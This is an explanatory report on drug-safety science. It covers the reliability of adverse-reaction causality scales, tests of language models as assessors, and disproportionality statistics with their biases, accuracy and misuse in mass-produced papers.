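Naranjo and colleagues tested their scale on 63 case reports drawn at random from a year's reports in five leading medical journals. Two physicians and four pharmacists first graded the cases using ordinary definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Pairs of raters agreed on 41% to 57% of cases, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.37. Six weeks later the raters graded the same cases with the scale, in a new order, and the kappas rose to between 0.69 and 0.86.

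Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this improvement. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes two attempts in which assessors agreed about as well without the scale as with it. The original test had the advantage of using published case reports, which contain more detail than routine ones, and its raters had already seen every case once before they used the scale. Nobody graded the cases a second time with the ordinary definitions, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the gain came from practice.

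Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues tried to improve on the Naranjo scale in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool* (2011). While studying children admitted to hospital, they found that they had to answer "do not know" to many of the Naranjo questions, which kept the scores down. Some children had repeated episodes of fever and low white-cell counts during chemotherapy. All the investigators considered these definite reactions, but the Naranjo scores fell short of "definite". Gallagher and colleagues replaced the points with a flowchart, the Liverpool tool. An early version produced "definite" in 85% of gradings. With the next version, agreement between raters had a kappa of 0.27 on ten children's cases and 0.13 on ten adults' cases.

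The seven investigators then tested the final version themselves. On 37 randomly chosen case reports from a pharmacy journal, their overall kappa was 0.43. On 40 new hospital cases it was 0.60, compared with 0.44 when they used the Naranjo scale. They call 0.60 "good", although it is the top of "moderate" in the bands they cite. Each method produced 280 grades for those 40 cases, of which 133 were "definite" with the Liverpool tool but only four with the Naranjo scale. Agreement between raters can't show which method was closer to the truth.

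Mouton and colleagues believe they were the first to measure agreement between raters on the Liverpool tool since its development. Four raters in Cape Town who had not helped develop the tool assessed 48 drug-event pairs from patients admitted to South African hospitals. For each pair, two randomly assigned raters used the WHO-UMC categories and the other two used the Liverpool tool, so nobody graded the same case twice. Raters agreed exactly on 34 of the 48 pairs with WHO-UMC (kappa 0.61) and on 22 with the Liverpool tool (kappa 0.27).

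Most of the disagreement was over two questions that require clinical judgement: how likely an underlying disease was to have caused the event, and whether objective evidence supported the drug's supposed mechanism. The odds that a clinician would call disease an unlikely cause were about five times the odds for a pharmacist. Pharmacists and physicians also differed over alternative causes in Naranjo's study.

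The Liverpool flowchart also discards evidence, because in about half of the assessments the rater's path skipped the questions on rechallenge and earlier reactions. In three cases, including one of low blood sugar in a patient on insulin, both raters using WHO-UMC chose "certain" and both raters using the Liverpool tool chose "probable". However, the comparison is somewhat biased towards WHO-UMC, because the raters were used to grading by overall judgement and had only just learned the Liverpool tool.

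*Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compared ten methods on 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital. The four judges were an experienced pharmacist and three final-year pharmacy students with 12 hours of training. WHO-UMC and a much simpler algorithm tied for the highest kappa, 0.36. Varallo and colleagues recommend WHO-UMC, but the 95% confidence interval for its kappa runs from 0.10 to 0.53, a range that includes the kappas of all ten methods.

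| Study | Cases | Raters | Method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 63 published reports | 6 | Ordinary definitions | 0.21–0.37 (pairs) |
| Naranjo and colleagues | 63 published reports | 6 | Naranjo scale | 0.69–0.86 (pairs) |
| Gallagher and colleagues | 37 published reports | 7 | Liverpool tool | 0.43 |
| Gallagher and colleagues | 40 hospital cases | 7 | Liverpool tool | 0.60 |
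| Gallagher and colleagues | 40 hospital cases | 7 | Naranjo scale | 0.44 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 48 hospital pairs | 4 | WHO-UMC | 0.61 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 48 hospital pairs | 4 | Liverpool tool | 0.27 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 44 hospital cases | 4 | WHO-UMC | 0.36 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 44 hospital cases | 4 | Liverpool tool | 0.29 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 44 hospital cases | 4 | Naranjo scale | 0.20 |

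Agreement on the Naranjo scale ranges from 0.20 to 0.86, so the choice of raters and cases seems to matter at least as much as the method. Practising together probably helps too. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality Assessment*, compared language models' grades with those of three experts. The experts missed the study's target for agreement on a first batch of practice cases. After discussing how to read the WHO-UMC criteria, they reached a kappa of 0.64 on a second batch and 0.76 on the main set. Those cases were better documented than most, which would also have raised agreement.

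### Checking grades against the truth

These studies measure reliability (whether assessors give the same grade), not validity (whether the grade is right). Assessors who called every report "possible" would agree perfectly, but their grades would be useless.

To test validity, researchers need an independent way of knowing whether the drug caused each event, and they rarely have one. Laboratories sometimes find a physical trace, such as mumps vaccine virus in patients' spinal fluid. A positive rechallenge is also strong evidence, but Ha and colleagues found one in only 6,228 of the 1,484,350 cases the FDA released for 2024, or 0.4%. Cases with such evidence are also the easiest to judge, so a method could get all of them right and still do badly on ordinary reports.

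Naranjo and colleagues admitted that their raters could agree and "all be wrong". In place of a known right answer, they mainly used the consensus of three experts from among the paper's own authors, which the six raters matched on 79% to 84% of cases. The scores also correlated well (0.82) with those from a longer algorithm, but the two methods rely on much the same evidence and could share the same mistakes. Events with a definite non-drug cause received negative scores, which is a more independent check. It shows that the scale can reject clear coincidences, but not that it can separate "possible" from "probable".

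Later researchers have also used expert opinion as the standard. Mouton and colleagues cite one comparison in which the Liverpool tool and the Naranjo scale had identical sensitivity and specificity against expert consensus. In another, trainee specialists using the Liverpool tool matched a panel's predetermined answers in 20% to 65% of cases. *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm* tested the scale on cases that a panel of physicians had already judged in a large Japanese study. The full scale and a version with only four yes-or-no questions both identified likely reactions efficiently. The four questions covered timing, improvement after stopping the drug, recurrence and other causes.

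A method that reproduces expert opinion is useful where experts are scarce, but it also reproduces their errors. If a reaction is new and every expert on the panel wrongly blames the patient's disease, a method that agrees with them will score well. *Comparison of agreement and rational uses of the WHO and Naranjo adverse event causality assessment tools* states that no true gold standard exists and that neither tool has been properly validated.

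Population data allow a partial check on grades as a group. Suppose a drug doubles the rate of an illness, so that it causes about half of the cases among its users, though nobody can tell which half. If assessors graded a representative sample of those cases and called 90% of them "probable" or "certain", they would seem too ready to blame the drug. But neither the WHO-UMC categories nor the Naranjo scale specifies what share of "probable" cases the drug should have caused, so it is hard to measure how far off the assessors are. Assessors who work with odds give each case a probability, and researchers can compare the average probability directly with the expected half.

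### The case for and against structured grades

Supporters of structured methods point to the weakness of unaided judgement, which one critic quoted by Mouton and colleagues called "neither reproducible, valid, nor accountable". When assessors write down their answers, others can see where they differ or make mistakes, whether or not the final grade is right. Naranjo and colleagues used such answers to trace most disagreement to question 5, and a reader can use them to find the wrong total in Hariri's case report.

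The Uppsala Monitoring Centre also values grading partly because it educates assessors and improves their scientific evaluation. Its director, Marie Lindquist, opened the conference recorded in its *Causality assessment in an evolving pharmacovigilance landscape* (2012) by defending the close study of single cases. She argued that finding out why a patient did badly on a treatment may protect later patients, even if nobody can prove what happened.

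Critics answer that a score makes a judgement look like a measurement. Gallagher and colleagues note that nobody has justified the points on the Naranjo scale or the boundaries between its categories, and Varallo and colleagues call such weights arbitrary. Hutchinson and Lane, who had helped to develop the Bayesian method, objected in 1989 to pursuing agreement. As Mouton and colleagues summarise it, their argument was that a grade expresses the assessor's uncertainty about the evidence, not a property of the reaction, and that disagreement between assessors is valuable information. If one expert thinks a case "probable" and another thinks it "unlikely", a regulator learns more from hearing both views than from a compromise of "possible".

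The Uppsala centre accepts much of this criticism. In its guidance on the WHO-UMC system, the centre says that standardised assessment cannot prove causation, quantify the drug's contribution, measure likelihood accurately, distinguish valid from invalid cases or turn uncertainty into certainty. It adds that no such system has been shown to estimate likelihood precisely and reliably. The agreement studies support that caution. An assessor's answers to the separate questions deserve more trust than the total score, because a reader can check each answer against the report. According to *Trust but Verify*, assessment at the FDA still relies mainly on expert judgement, and reviewers read series of cases alongside product labels and statistics.

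### Language models as assessors

The FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, and experts cannot assess them all closely. Several groups have therefore tested whether language models could do some of the grading. Ohta's *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* found no existing systematic or scoping review of AI methods for this task. Ohta's own review is due for submission by the end of 2026.

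In 2025, Abate and colleagues tested general-purpose models on reports about COVID-19 vaccines, using a WHO assessment method. Median agreement with experts across the questions was 71% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 53% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026). The models had trouble recognising side effects already listed in the product information, and their clinical reasoning was inconsistent.

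In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026) tested three small models with biomedical training on 150 American reports. The best combination of model, prompt and method gave the same final category as the human assessors in 64% of cases, and the models often produced irrelevant text. The two human assessors agreed with each other on every question in all 150 reports. No other study here found nearly as much agreement, so the assessors may not have worked fully independently, or the reports may have been so sparse that most answers were obvious.

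A follow-up study, *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), adjusted the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Agreement on the final category rose from 45% to 72%. On the question about timing, agreement was 64%, but kappa was only 0.01, meaning the agreement was barely better than chance.

Ha and colleagues tested newer models, two versions each of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5, on 55 FDA cases, which yielded 337 drug-level assessments. They compared the models' grades with the majority grade of their three experts. Kappa ranged from 0.37 to 0.64, and accuracy from 58% to 80%, depending on the model and prompt. The experts had graded 61% of the pairs "unlikely", so always answering "unlikely" would have been more accurate than the worst combination of model and prompt.

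The most accurate combination did well on "certain", "probable" and "unlikely", but it scored only 0.29 on "possible", on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false ones. That is a serious weakness, because "possible" is one of the two most common grades in practice. When Ha and colleagues ran the combination five times, its answers agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.92 but with the experts' answers at only 0.64, so it was repeating many of the same disagreements each time.

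MARCA, the system that Lopez and colleagues built, divides the work among four language-model agents. They search the literature, check the drug's label, classify the evidence and reason about the case. On 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 reports, the final Naranjo category matched the human reference for 79% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. Lopez and colleagues do not claim that it can replace experts, and several features of the test make the 79% less impressive than it sounds:

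- The agents did not assign the scores. A junior assessor read their output and did so, and a junior assessor, apparently the same person, had also produced the first draft of the human reference.
- On five of the ten questions, every pair scored zero in both sets of assessments, because the reports lacked the information. Agreement on those questions was 100% by default.
- The reference contained 867 "doubtful" pairs, 685 "possible", ten "probable" and no "definite" ones. Grading every pair "doubtful" would have matched it 56% of the time.
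- One report supplied 371 of the pairs, almost a quarter of the total.

Even without these problems, agreement with experts would not show that a model was right, because the experts' grades are unverified. For question 10, on objective evidence, MARCA's agent classifies the name of the event as either a visible or measurable sign or a symptom that only the patient can feel, and it counts all psychiatric disorders as symptoms. It does not check whether anyone confirmed the event. The human scores match this rule almost perfectly (kappa 0.92), which suggests that the assessors followed a similar convention. Under this rule, the case of the soldier in Jeddah would get no point, although a psychiatrist examined him and recorded his symptoms on a rating scale.

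The largest disagreement was over question 5, on other possible causes, where kappa was only 0.27. The MARCA-assisted score was lower than the human reference for 205 pairs and higher for 23, so the system accepted other explanations more often. Those explanations may have been implausible, or they may have been real causes that the human assessors missed. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which from their data. Newer models might agree with experts more often, but researchers would still need independent evidence of what caused each event to know whether the grades were correct.

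## What can be learned by comparing drug reports with one another?

Grading cases one at a time is too slow for the number of reports that arrive. It can also miss a new reaction scattered across dozens of reports, each graded only "possible". Regulators therefore use disproportionality analysis to screen whole databases by computer for drug-event pairs that people report unusually often.

*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the 1970s and its first use to 1992. A few organisations began routine screening in the late 1990s, mainly to decide which reports their experts should examine first.

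Raw report counts would be a poor guide to how dangerous a drug is. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary drug, gives an example from human medicine, with 727 reports in 2024 for paracetamol and ten for meloxicam, both painkillers. The difference is probably because far more people take paracetamol, which is unlikely to be 70 times as dangerous. Disproportionality analysis partly gets around the lack of figures on how many people take each drug by comparing the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular event with the share among reports on other drugs.

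### The two-by-two table

Suppose that a database holds 100,000 reports. The numbers here are invented.

| | Event of interest | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a = 12 | b = 988 | 1,000 |
| Other drugs | c = 300 | d = 98,700 | 99,000 |
| Total | 312 | 99,688 | 100,000 |

The event makes up 1.2% of the drug's reports and about 0.3% of the reports on other drugs. Dividing one share by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

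PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 0.012 / 0.00303 = 3.96.

In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the PRR on the United Kingdom's Yellow Card database. Their minimum criteria were three cases, a PRR of 2 and a chi-squared value of 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Here it is about 26, so the pair passes easily.

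The method was tried on 15 newly marketed drugs with especially large numbers of reports. Between 1996 and 1998, 481 drug-event pairs met the criteria. About 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the disease under treatment, and 17%, or roughly 80 pairs, needed further evaluation. The known reactions suggest the method can find real harms, although doctors may have reported some of these reactions because they already knew the drugs could cause them.

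European Medicines Agency (EMA) guidance calls a drug-event pair that passes a statistical test a "signal of disproportionate reporting". This report calls it a "flag" to avoid confusion with a full signal, which requires someone to judge that the evidence deserves investigation.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses the same four counts:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (12 × 98,700) / (988 × 300) = 4.00.

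It is close to the PRR because the event is rare in both rows. Its 95% confidence interval is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)],

which runs from about 2.2 to 7.1. The four fractions under the square root add up to 0.088, and 1/12 alone contributes 0.083. Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from having only 12 reports of the pair, and a larger database would barely narrow the interval unless it held more of them. The interval covers random variation only. If half of the 12 reports were copies, the formula would not correct for it.

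### Handling small counts

A third approach starts from the number of reports that would be expected if the drug and the event were unrelated:

expected = (reports on the drug × reports of the event) / all reports = (1,000 × 312) / 100,000 = 3.12.

The observed count of 12 is 3.85 times the expected count. This ratio is unstable when counts are small. If the expected count for a rarely used drug and a rare event is 0.02, a single report gives a ratio of 50, and that report could be a coincidence or a data-entry error.

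Analysts deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls ratios from sparse data towards 1. The information component (IC), which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses, adds half a report to both counts and takes a logarithm to base 2:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)].

An IC of 0 means the pair appears as often as expected, and each extra unit doubles the shrunken ratio. For the 12 reports, the IC is log₂(12.5/3.62), or 1.79. For the single report, it is log₂(1.5/0.52), or 1.53. Even one report can give a positive IC, so the interval matters too.

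pvda's *Information component*, the documentation of a software package, gives the steps. The analyst takes a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, with shape observed + 0.5 and rate expected + 0.5. The logarithms of its 2.5% and 97.5% points are the limits of a 95% credibility interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The usual rule flags a pair if the lower limit is above 0.

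| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | IC | 95% interval | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 1.53 | −2.27 to 3.17 | No |
| 3 | 0.02 | 150 | 2.75 | 0.70 to 3.94 | Yes |
| 12 | 3.12 | 3.85 | 1.79 | 0.86 to 2.49 | Yes |

Under the formula, a pair with exactly three reports can be flagged if the expected count is below about 0.34, although according to pvda the lower limit can exceed 0 only with more than three. Fusaroli and colleagues found such a case in VigiBase, which had three reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, with the psoriasis drug efalizumab, against 0.1 expected.

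Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011) argue in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* that a significance test alone is not enough, because it does not distinguish large departures from the expected number of reports from small ones. In a database of millions of reports, even an excess of a few per cent can be statistically significant.

The FDA has used a related measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). Analysts treat the number of reports for a pair as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean λ × expected, where λ is the pair's underlying reporting ratio. They assume that the values of λ for all pairs in the database come from a common distribution, the prior, as rOpenSci's *Introduction to pvEBayes* explains. The method is called "empirical" because they estimate the prior from the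 database itself. They then use Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the count for one pair, which gives a distribution for that pair's λ. The EBGM is the geometric mean of this distribution.

The IC follows the same logic with a fixed prior worth half an observed and half an expected report. With the EBGM, the amount of shrinkage depends on how widely ratios vary across the database. If the prior is a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, the result for N reports against E expected is

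EBGM = exp[ψ(α + N)] / (β + E),

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function that statistical software supplies. The FDA's version mixes two gamma distributions, which makes the algebra longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a single gamma distribution with α = β = 2 fits the database. The lone report then has an EBGM of about 1.2 instead of a raw ratio of 50, and the pair with 12 reports has an EBGM of about 2.6.

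*Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a study of a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs, lists common thresholds for all four measures. Applied to the invented table, they give different answers:

| Measure | Result for the 12 reports | Threshold | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3.96, chi-squared 26 | At least 3 reports, PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4 | Yes |
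| ROR | 4.00, lower limit 2.2 | At least 3 reports, lower limit above 1 | Yes |
| IC | 1.79, lower limit 0.86 | Lower limit above 0 | Yes |
| EBGM | 2.6, lower limit 1.7 | Lower limit above 2 | No |

The disagreement has more to do with the thresholds than with the formulas. For the ROR and the IC, the lower limit only has to show that the pair is over-reported at all. For the EBGM, it has to show that the pair appears more than twice as often as expected. (The EBGM's lower limit is by convention the 5% point of its distribution.)

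### Why a high ratio is not a risk

A PRR of 3.96 does not mean that the drug makes the event four times as likely. The 12 reports could come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million. Even if doctors had reported every case, the risk would be about 1 in 830 with 10,000 patients and 1 in 830,000 with 10 million, but the PRR would be the same.

The ratio also depends on what else people report about the drug. If the drug causes nausea and 1,000 new reports of nausea arrive, the 12 reports become 0.6% of the drug's total. The PRR falls to 1.98 and the pair no longer meets the criteria, even though the event is as common among patients as before. For the same reason, a drug with few other side effects can have a high ratio for a harm it rarely causes, so ranking drugs by their ratios doesn't rank them by danger.

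Some researchers have found that these ratios correlate with relative risks from trials and population studies, and have proposed using them as an early indication of how important a reaction may be. In *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) reply that the correlations vary greatly between drugs and reactions and tend to be inflated, especially when researchers leave biases uncorrected. They strongly advise against using a ratio to measure risk.

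A drug may cause a reaction even when the ratio of observed to expected reports is low. VigiBase holds 31 reports of photosensitivity, an abnormal skin reaction to light, with the asthma drug montelukast, against 37 expected. The Uppsala centre nevertheless identified the pair as a signal in 2009 after reading the 16 cases then on file. They came from eight countries, and montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of them. In four cases the reaction resolved after the patient stopped the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient took it again. Disproportionality analysis gives each of these reports the same weight as a report with no dates, so a few informative cases can go unnoticed when the total is no higher than expected.

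### How the reports distort the ratios

Comparing reports is fair only if patients on the drug and patients on other drugs were equally prone to the event, and if people were equally likely to report it. Fusaroli and colleagues say these assumptions rarely hold. They used almost 40 million VigiBase reports to show how wrong a simple analysis can be.

| Drug and event | Observed / expected at first | Observed / expected in a closer analysis | Source of distortion |
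|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccine and autism | 42 / 0.4 in 1999 | 1 / 0.03 up to 1998 | Publicity |
| Docetaxel and anhedonia (loss of pleasure) | 886 / 101 | 67 / 97 without reports listing the same seven events | Probable lawsuit |
| Venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown), to 2003 | 15 / 23 | 14 / 6 without statin cases | Masking |
| Insulin and ischaemic stroke | 167 / 114 | 81 / 166 when the reason for treatment was diabetes | Indication |
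| Hydrochlorothiazide and cough | 512 / 455 | 322 / 331 without ACE inhibitors | Another drug |
| Polio vaccine and growth retardation | 36 / 11 | 34 / 31 from 28 days to 2 years of age | Age |
| Finasteride and breast cancer | 59 / 47 | 47 / 1 in men | Sex |

A fraudulent paper, since retracted, claimed that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism. The media attention led many more people to report autism after MMR vaccination, although the vaccine had not changed. Autism reports also rose for other vaccines that do not cause it. Plotting the ratio over time can help an analyst spot the effect of publicity, because a sudden jump after a news story or a regulator's warning may be a change in reporting. It can also be a new hazard, so timing alone cannot show which it is.

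The anhedonia reports for docetaxel, a cancer drug, are an example of reports that are not independent. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% of them listed the same seven events: anhedonia, hair loss, anxiety, discomfort, emotional distress, injury and pain. Only six other reports in VigiBase have that combination. The likely source is a single lawsuit. Fusaroli and colleagues had already excluded suspected duplicates, so software that removes copies would not necessarily have solved the problem. The patients may have been different people, but 886 similar claims prepared for one lawsuit would be much weaker evidence than 886 separate observations.

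True duplicates inflate the count more directly. One copied report turns two cases into three, the minimum for a flag under the criteria of Evans and colleagues. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, began with 21.6 million raw FDA records and removed 3.4 million (16%) by keeping only the latest version of each numbered case. This catches follow-up reports but misses copies filed under different case numbers.

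Masking occurs when many reports of an event with one drug hide a real excess of reports with another. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of the reports of it in VigiBase. They make the event look common across the database, which raises the expected count for every other drug. A simple analysis would not have flagged venlafaxine, an antidepressant the FDA approved in 1993, for rhabdomyolysis until 2010. With the statin cases removed, the flag appears in 2003. In the invented table, 700 extra reports of the event with one other drug would cut the PRR from 3.96 to about 1.2.

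Confounding by indication occurs when the disease being treated causes the reported event. Doctors prescribe insulin for diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke, so strokes make up a larger share of reports for insulin than for other drugs. When insulin is compared only with other drugs reported for diabetes, strokes make up a smaller share of reports for insulin than for the others. Reports for those other drugs may have distortions of their own, so this reversal is not evidence that insulin prevents strokes. Insulin reports that do not mention diabetes still show a slight excess of strokes, probably because many reporters leave out the reason for treatment.

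In an extreme version of this problem, a report lists the disease being treated as a reaction to the drug. Doctors prescribe lanadelumab only for hereditary angioedema, an inherited swelling disorder, yet VigiBase has 1,707 reports of that disorder as a reaction to the drug, against 0.6 expected. A reader with medical knowledge can dismiss this flag in seconds, but a purely statistical method would have great difficulty doing so.

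The remaining rows of the table involve other differences between patients. Hydrochlorothiazide, a blood-pressure drug, appears to cause coughs because patients often take it with ACE inhibitors, which do cause them. Polio vaccine appears linked to growth problems because children receive it at the ages when these problems tend to appear. The excess of breast cancer reports for finasteride was hidden because most of its users are men, who rarely get breast cancer, while many of the reports on other drugs come from women. It is still uncertain whether finasteride causes breast cancer in men, because registry studies conflict.

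The choice of medical terms can matter just as much. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, has three reports under the single term "respiratory tract infection", against two expected. Adding related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis raises the count to 109 against 83 expected, which is a clear excess. For efalizumab, peripheral nerve disorders as a group show no clear excess, but the specific term "demyelinating polyneuropathy" has ten reports against two expected. An analyst who always uses narrow terms, or always uses broad ones, will miss one of these excesses.

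Dividing reports into subgroups removes some distortions but can create others. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug with well-established effects on the heart, has 359 reports of heart failure against 152 expected. Keeping only serious reports removes the excess, leaving 261 against 291 expected. Cancer patients are frail, so even their reports of milder events often count as serious, while heart failure is nearly always serious whatever the drug. The restriction therefore keeps a larger share of pembrolizumab's other reports than it does for most drugs, which raises the number of heart failure reports expected. Statisticians call this collider bias, because the drug and the event both influence the variable used to select the reports.

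### How often the flags are right

To measure accuracy, researchers need drug-event pairs already known to be true or false. One widely used reference set comes from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), a project on methods for drug safety research. It contains 165 true pairs and 234 false ones, drawn from published studies and product labels. The pairs cover 181 drugs and four outcomes: acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, heart attack and gastrointestinal bleeding.

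Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, tested this set on more than 21 million VigiBase reports. They calculated the ROR in seven ways, changing which reports or comparison drugs they included.

| Reports or comparison used | True pairs missed, of 165 | False pairs flagged, of 234 |
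|---|---|---|
| All reports naming the drug as a suspect | 59 | 17 |
| United States only | 60 | 16 |
| Health professionals only | 71 | 14 |
| Serious cases only | 73 | 13 |
| Comparison with drugs for similar conditions | 86 | 39 |
| First five years after approval | 99 | 8 |
| Drugs taken at the same time, as well as suspects | 40 | 88 |

In the standard analysis, the ROR flagged 64% of the true pairs and 7% of the false ones. In the first five years after approval, when an early warning would be most useful, it flagged only 40% of the true pairs, and more than half of all the pairs in the set had no ROR, mostly because they had fewer than three reports.

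The choice of formula made little difference. With the standard set of reports, the IC missed 60 true pairs and flagged 16 false ones, almost the same as the ROR. But about 60% of all pairs changed between flagged and unflagged depending on which of the seven analyses was used, and only 37 true pairs were flagged in every analysis. A researcher who wants a particular result can therefore often find a defensible analysis that gives it. Khouri and colleagues recommend registering the analysis plan in advance and publishing several analyses together. The number of analyses that flagged a pair also helped distinguish true pairs from false ones, with a median of five out of seven for true pairs and zero for false pairs.

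A larger comparison by PROTECT, a European research project, led to a similar conclusion about formulas. Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, ran 15 algorithms on 220 products in seven databases, four of them belonging to drug companies. No method was best overall. Performance depended strongly on the threshold for a flag, while the choice of statistic hardly affected the performance an analyst could achieve. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell for every method as products aged. Absolute performance also depended on the database, so a regulator cannot assume that an accuracy figure from another country's system applies to its own.

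Results from the FDA's database are less encouraging. Researchers often summarise accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* reports AUCs of 0.62 for the IC and 0.60 for the EBGM on 158 OMOP pairs, using reports from 2004 to 2009. On 1,148 pairs from SIDER, a database of side effects listed on drug labels, the AUCs were 0.67 and 0.66.

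Disproportionality analysis also does poorly on medical records, even though these include people who took a drug without being harmed. *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, a systematic review, cites an AUC of 0.60 for it from six databases in EU-ADR, a European project that searched health records for drug reactions. The best method in the same study scored 0.75 by comparing each patient's time on a drug with their time off it. These figures come from health records and do not carry over directly to spontaneous reports.

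In all these tests, a method may detect a known reaction partly because doctors are more likely to recognise and report reactions they already know about. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* supports a fairer test, in which researchers use only the reports available up to a chosen year. The tests may also count correct flags as errors, because some pairs that OMOP classes as false may be real reactions.

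The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the pairs screened are true. Of the OMOP pairs, 41% are true, but the share will be much smaller when a regulator screens every combination in a database. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 pairs are true and the standard ROR performs as it did for Khouri and colleagues. It will flag 64 of the 100 true pairs and about 720 of the 9,900 false ones, so only one flag in 12 will be correct. Regulators can discard many false flags quickly because the event is already on the label or is the disease under treatment. For the rest, someone has to read the cases, which regulators then combine with evidence from trials and population studies.

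### The READUS-PV guideline

A published ratio is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the reports, the medical terms, the comparison drugs and the threshold. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues cite a review in which more than 75% of published disproportionality studies left out details needed to repeat the analysis. Another review estimated that over 66% overinterpreted their results by claiming causation without addressing bias, calculating risks from reports alone, or giving unjustified clinical advice.

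In response, 34 experts from universities, companies and regulators agreed on a reporting guideline called READUS-PV, published in 2024. Its checklist has 14 items for the article and four more for the abstract. Researchers should state why the analysis is needed, define the cases and the comparison group, justify their choices, say whether they reviewed individual reports, present all the results and discuss the limitations. The experts also agreed that a ratio has little value without a review of the cases and of what is already known about the drug.

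The guideline covers only how to report a study, so a researcher could complete the whole checklist for an unnecessary analysis. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a response to the guideline, supports its aim of transparency but calls its practical value in reducing false positives speculative until someone tests it. One test would be to apply the checklist to older studies whose flags researchers later confirmed or refuted.

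### The flood of mass-produced studies

The FDA's database is free to download, and calculating a PRR takes a few lines of code. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) reports that researchers published about 100 such studies in 2021, 600 in 2024, and more in the first nine months of 2025 than in all of 2024. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 of them in 2024, nearly 60% of its papers that year, while rejecting more than 80% of submissions. In July 2025 the journal stopped accepting these studies unless its editors had invited them.

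Charles Khouri, who led the OMOP test described above, is among the critics. He told Retraction Watch that the recent papers have "no research question". One paper linked sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension, a disease the drug treats. He worries that patients will stop taking useful drugs after reading a warning, and that other researchers will waste money checking it. The papers are unlikely to be retracted, because most use real data and contain no obvious fraud.

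Many of the papers apply several formulas to the same table. The study of heart and blood-pressure drugs mentioned earlier counted a flag as confirmed only if all four measures agreed, but the measures use the same counts and have the same biases, so their agreement adds little. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of eye drops, gives a formula for the ROR that is actually the shrunken ratio inside the IC, so its two estimates are the same number on different scales. Changing which reports go into the table, as Khouri and colleagues did in 2021, is a much better check than applying more formulas to it.

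Nobody has established how many of the papers come from paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts for sale. Matt Spick of the University of Surrey suspects that mills are combining open databases with generative AI. GRADE Working Group's *Do You Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes how he and his colleagues used trends from before 2023 to forecast the number of papers on 36 health datasets, then compared the forecasts with the actual numbers. As with drug reports, an excess over the expected number does not show what caused it.

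Wei Liu of Zhengzhou University, whom the Retraction Watch article names as a frequent contributor, commented there that a complete halt would go too far. Liu's team had published seven such papers in four years, mostly comparing similar drugs to look for reactions missing from their labels. Liu proposed stricter peer review that would require a clear question, a check against the label and enough reports. Another commenter, who had reviewed papers on a dangerous reaction to antidepressants and related drugs, replied that there are too few competent reviewers for the number of submissions.

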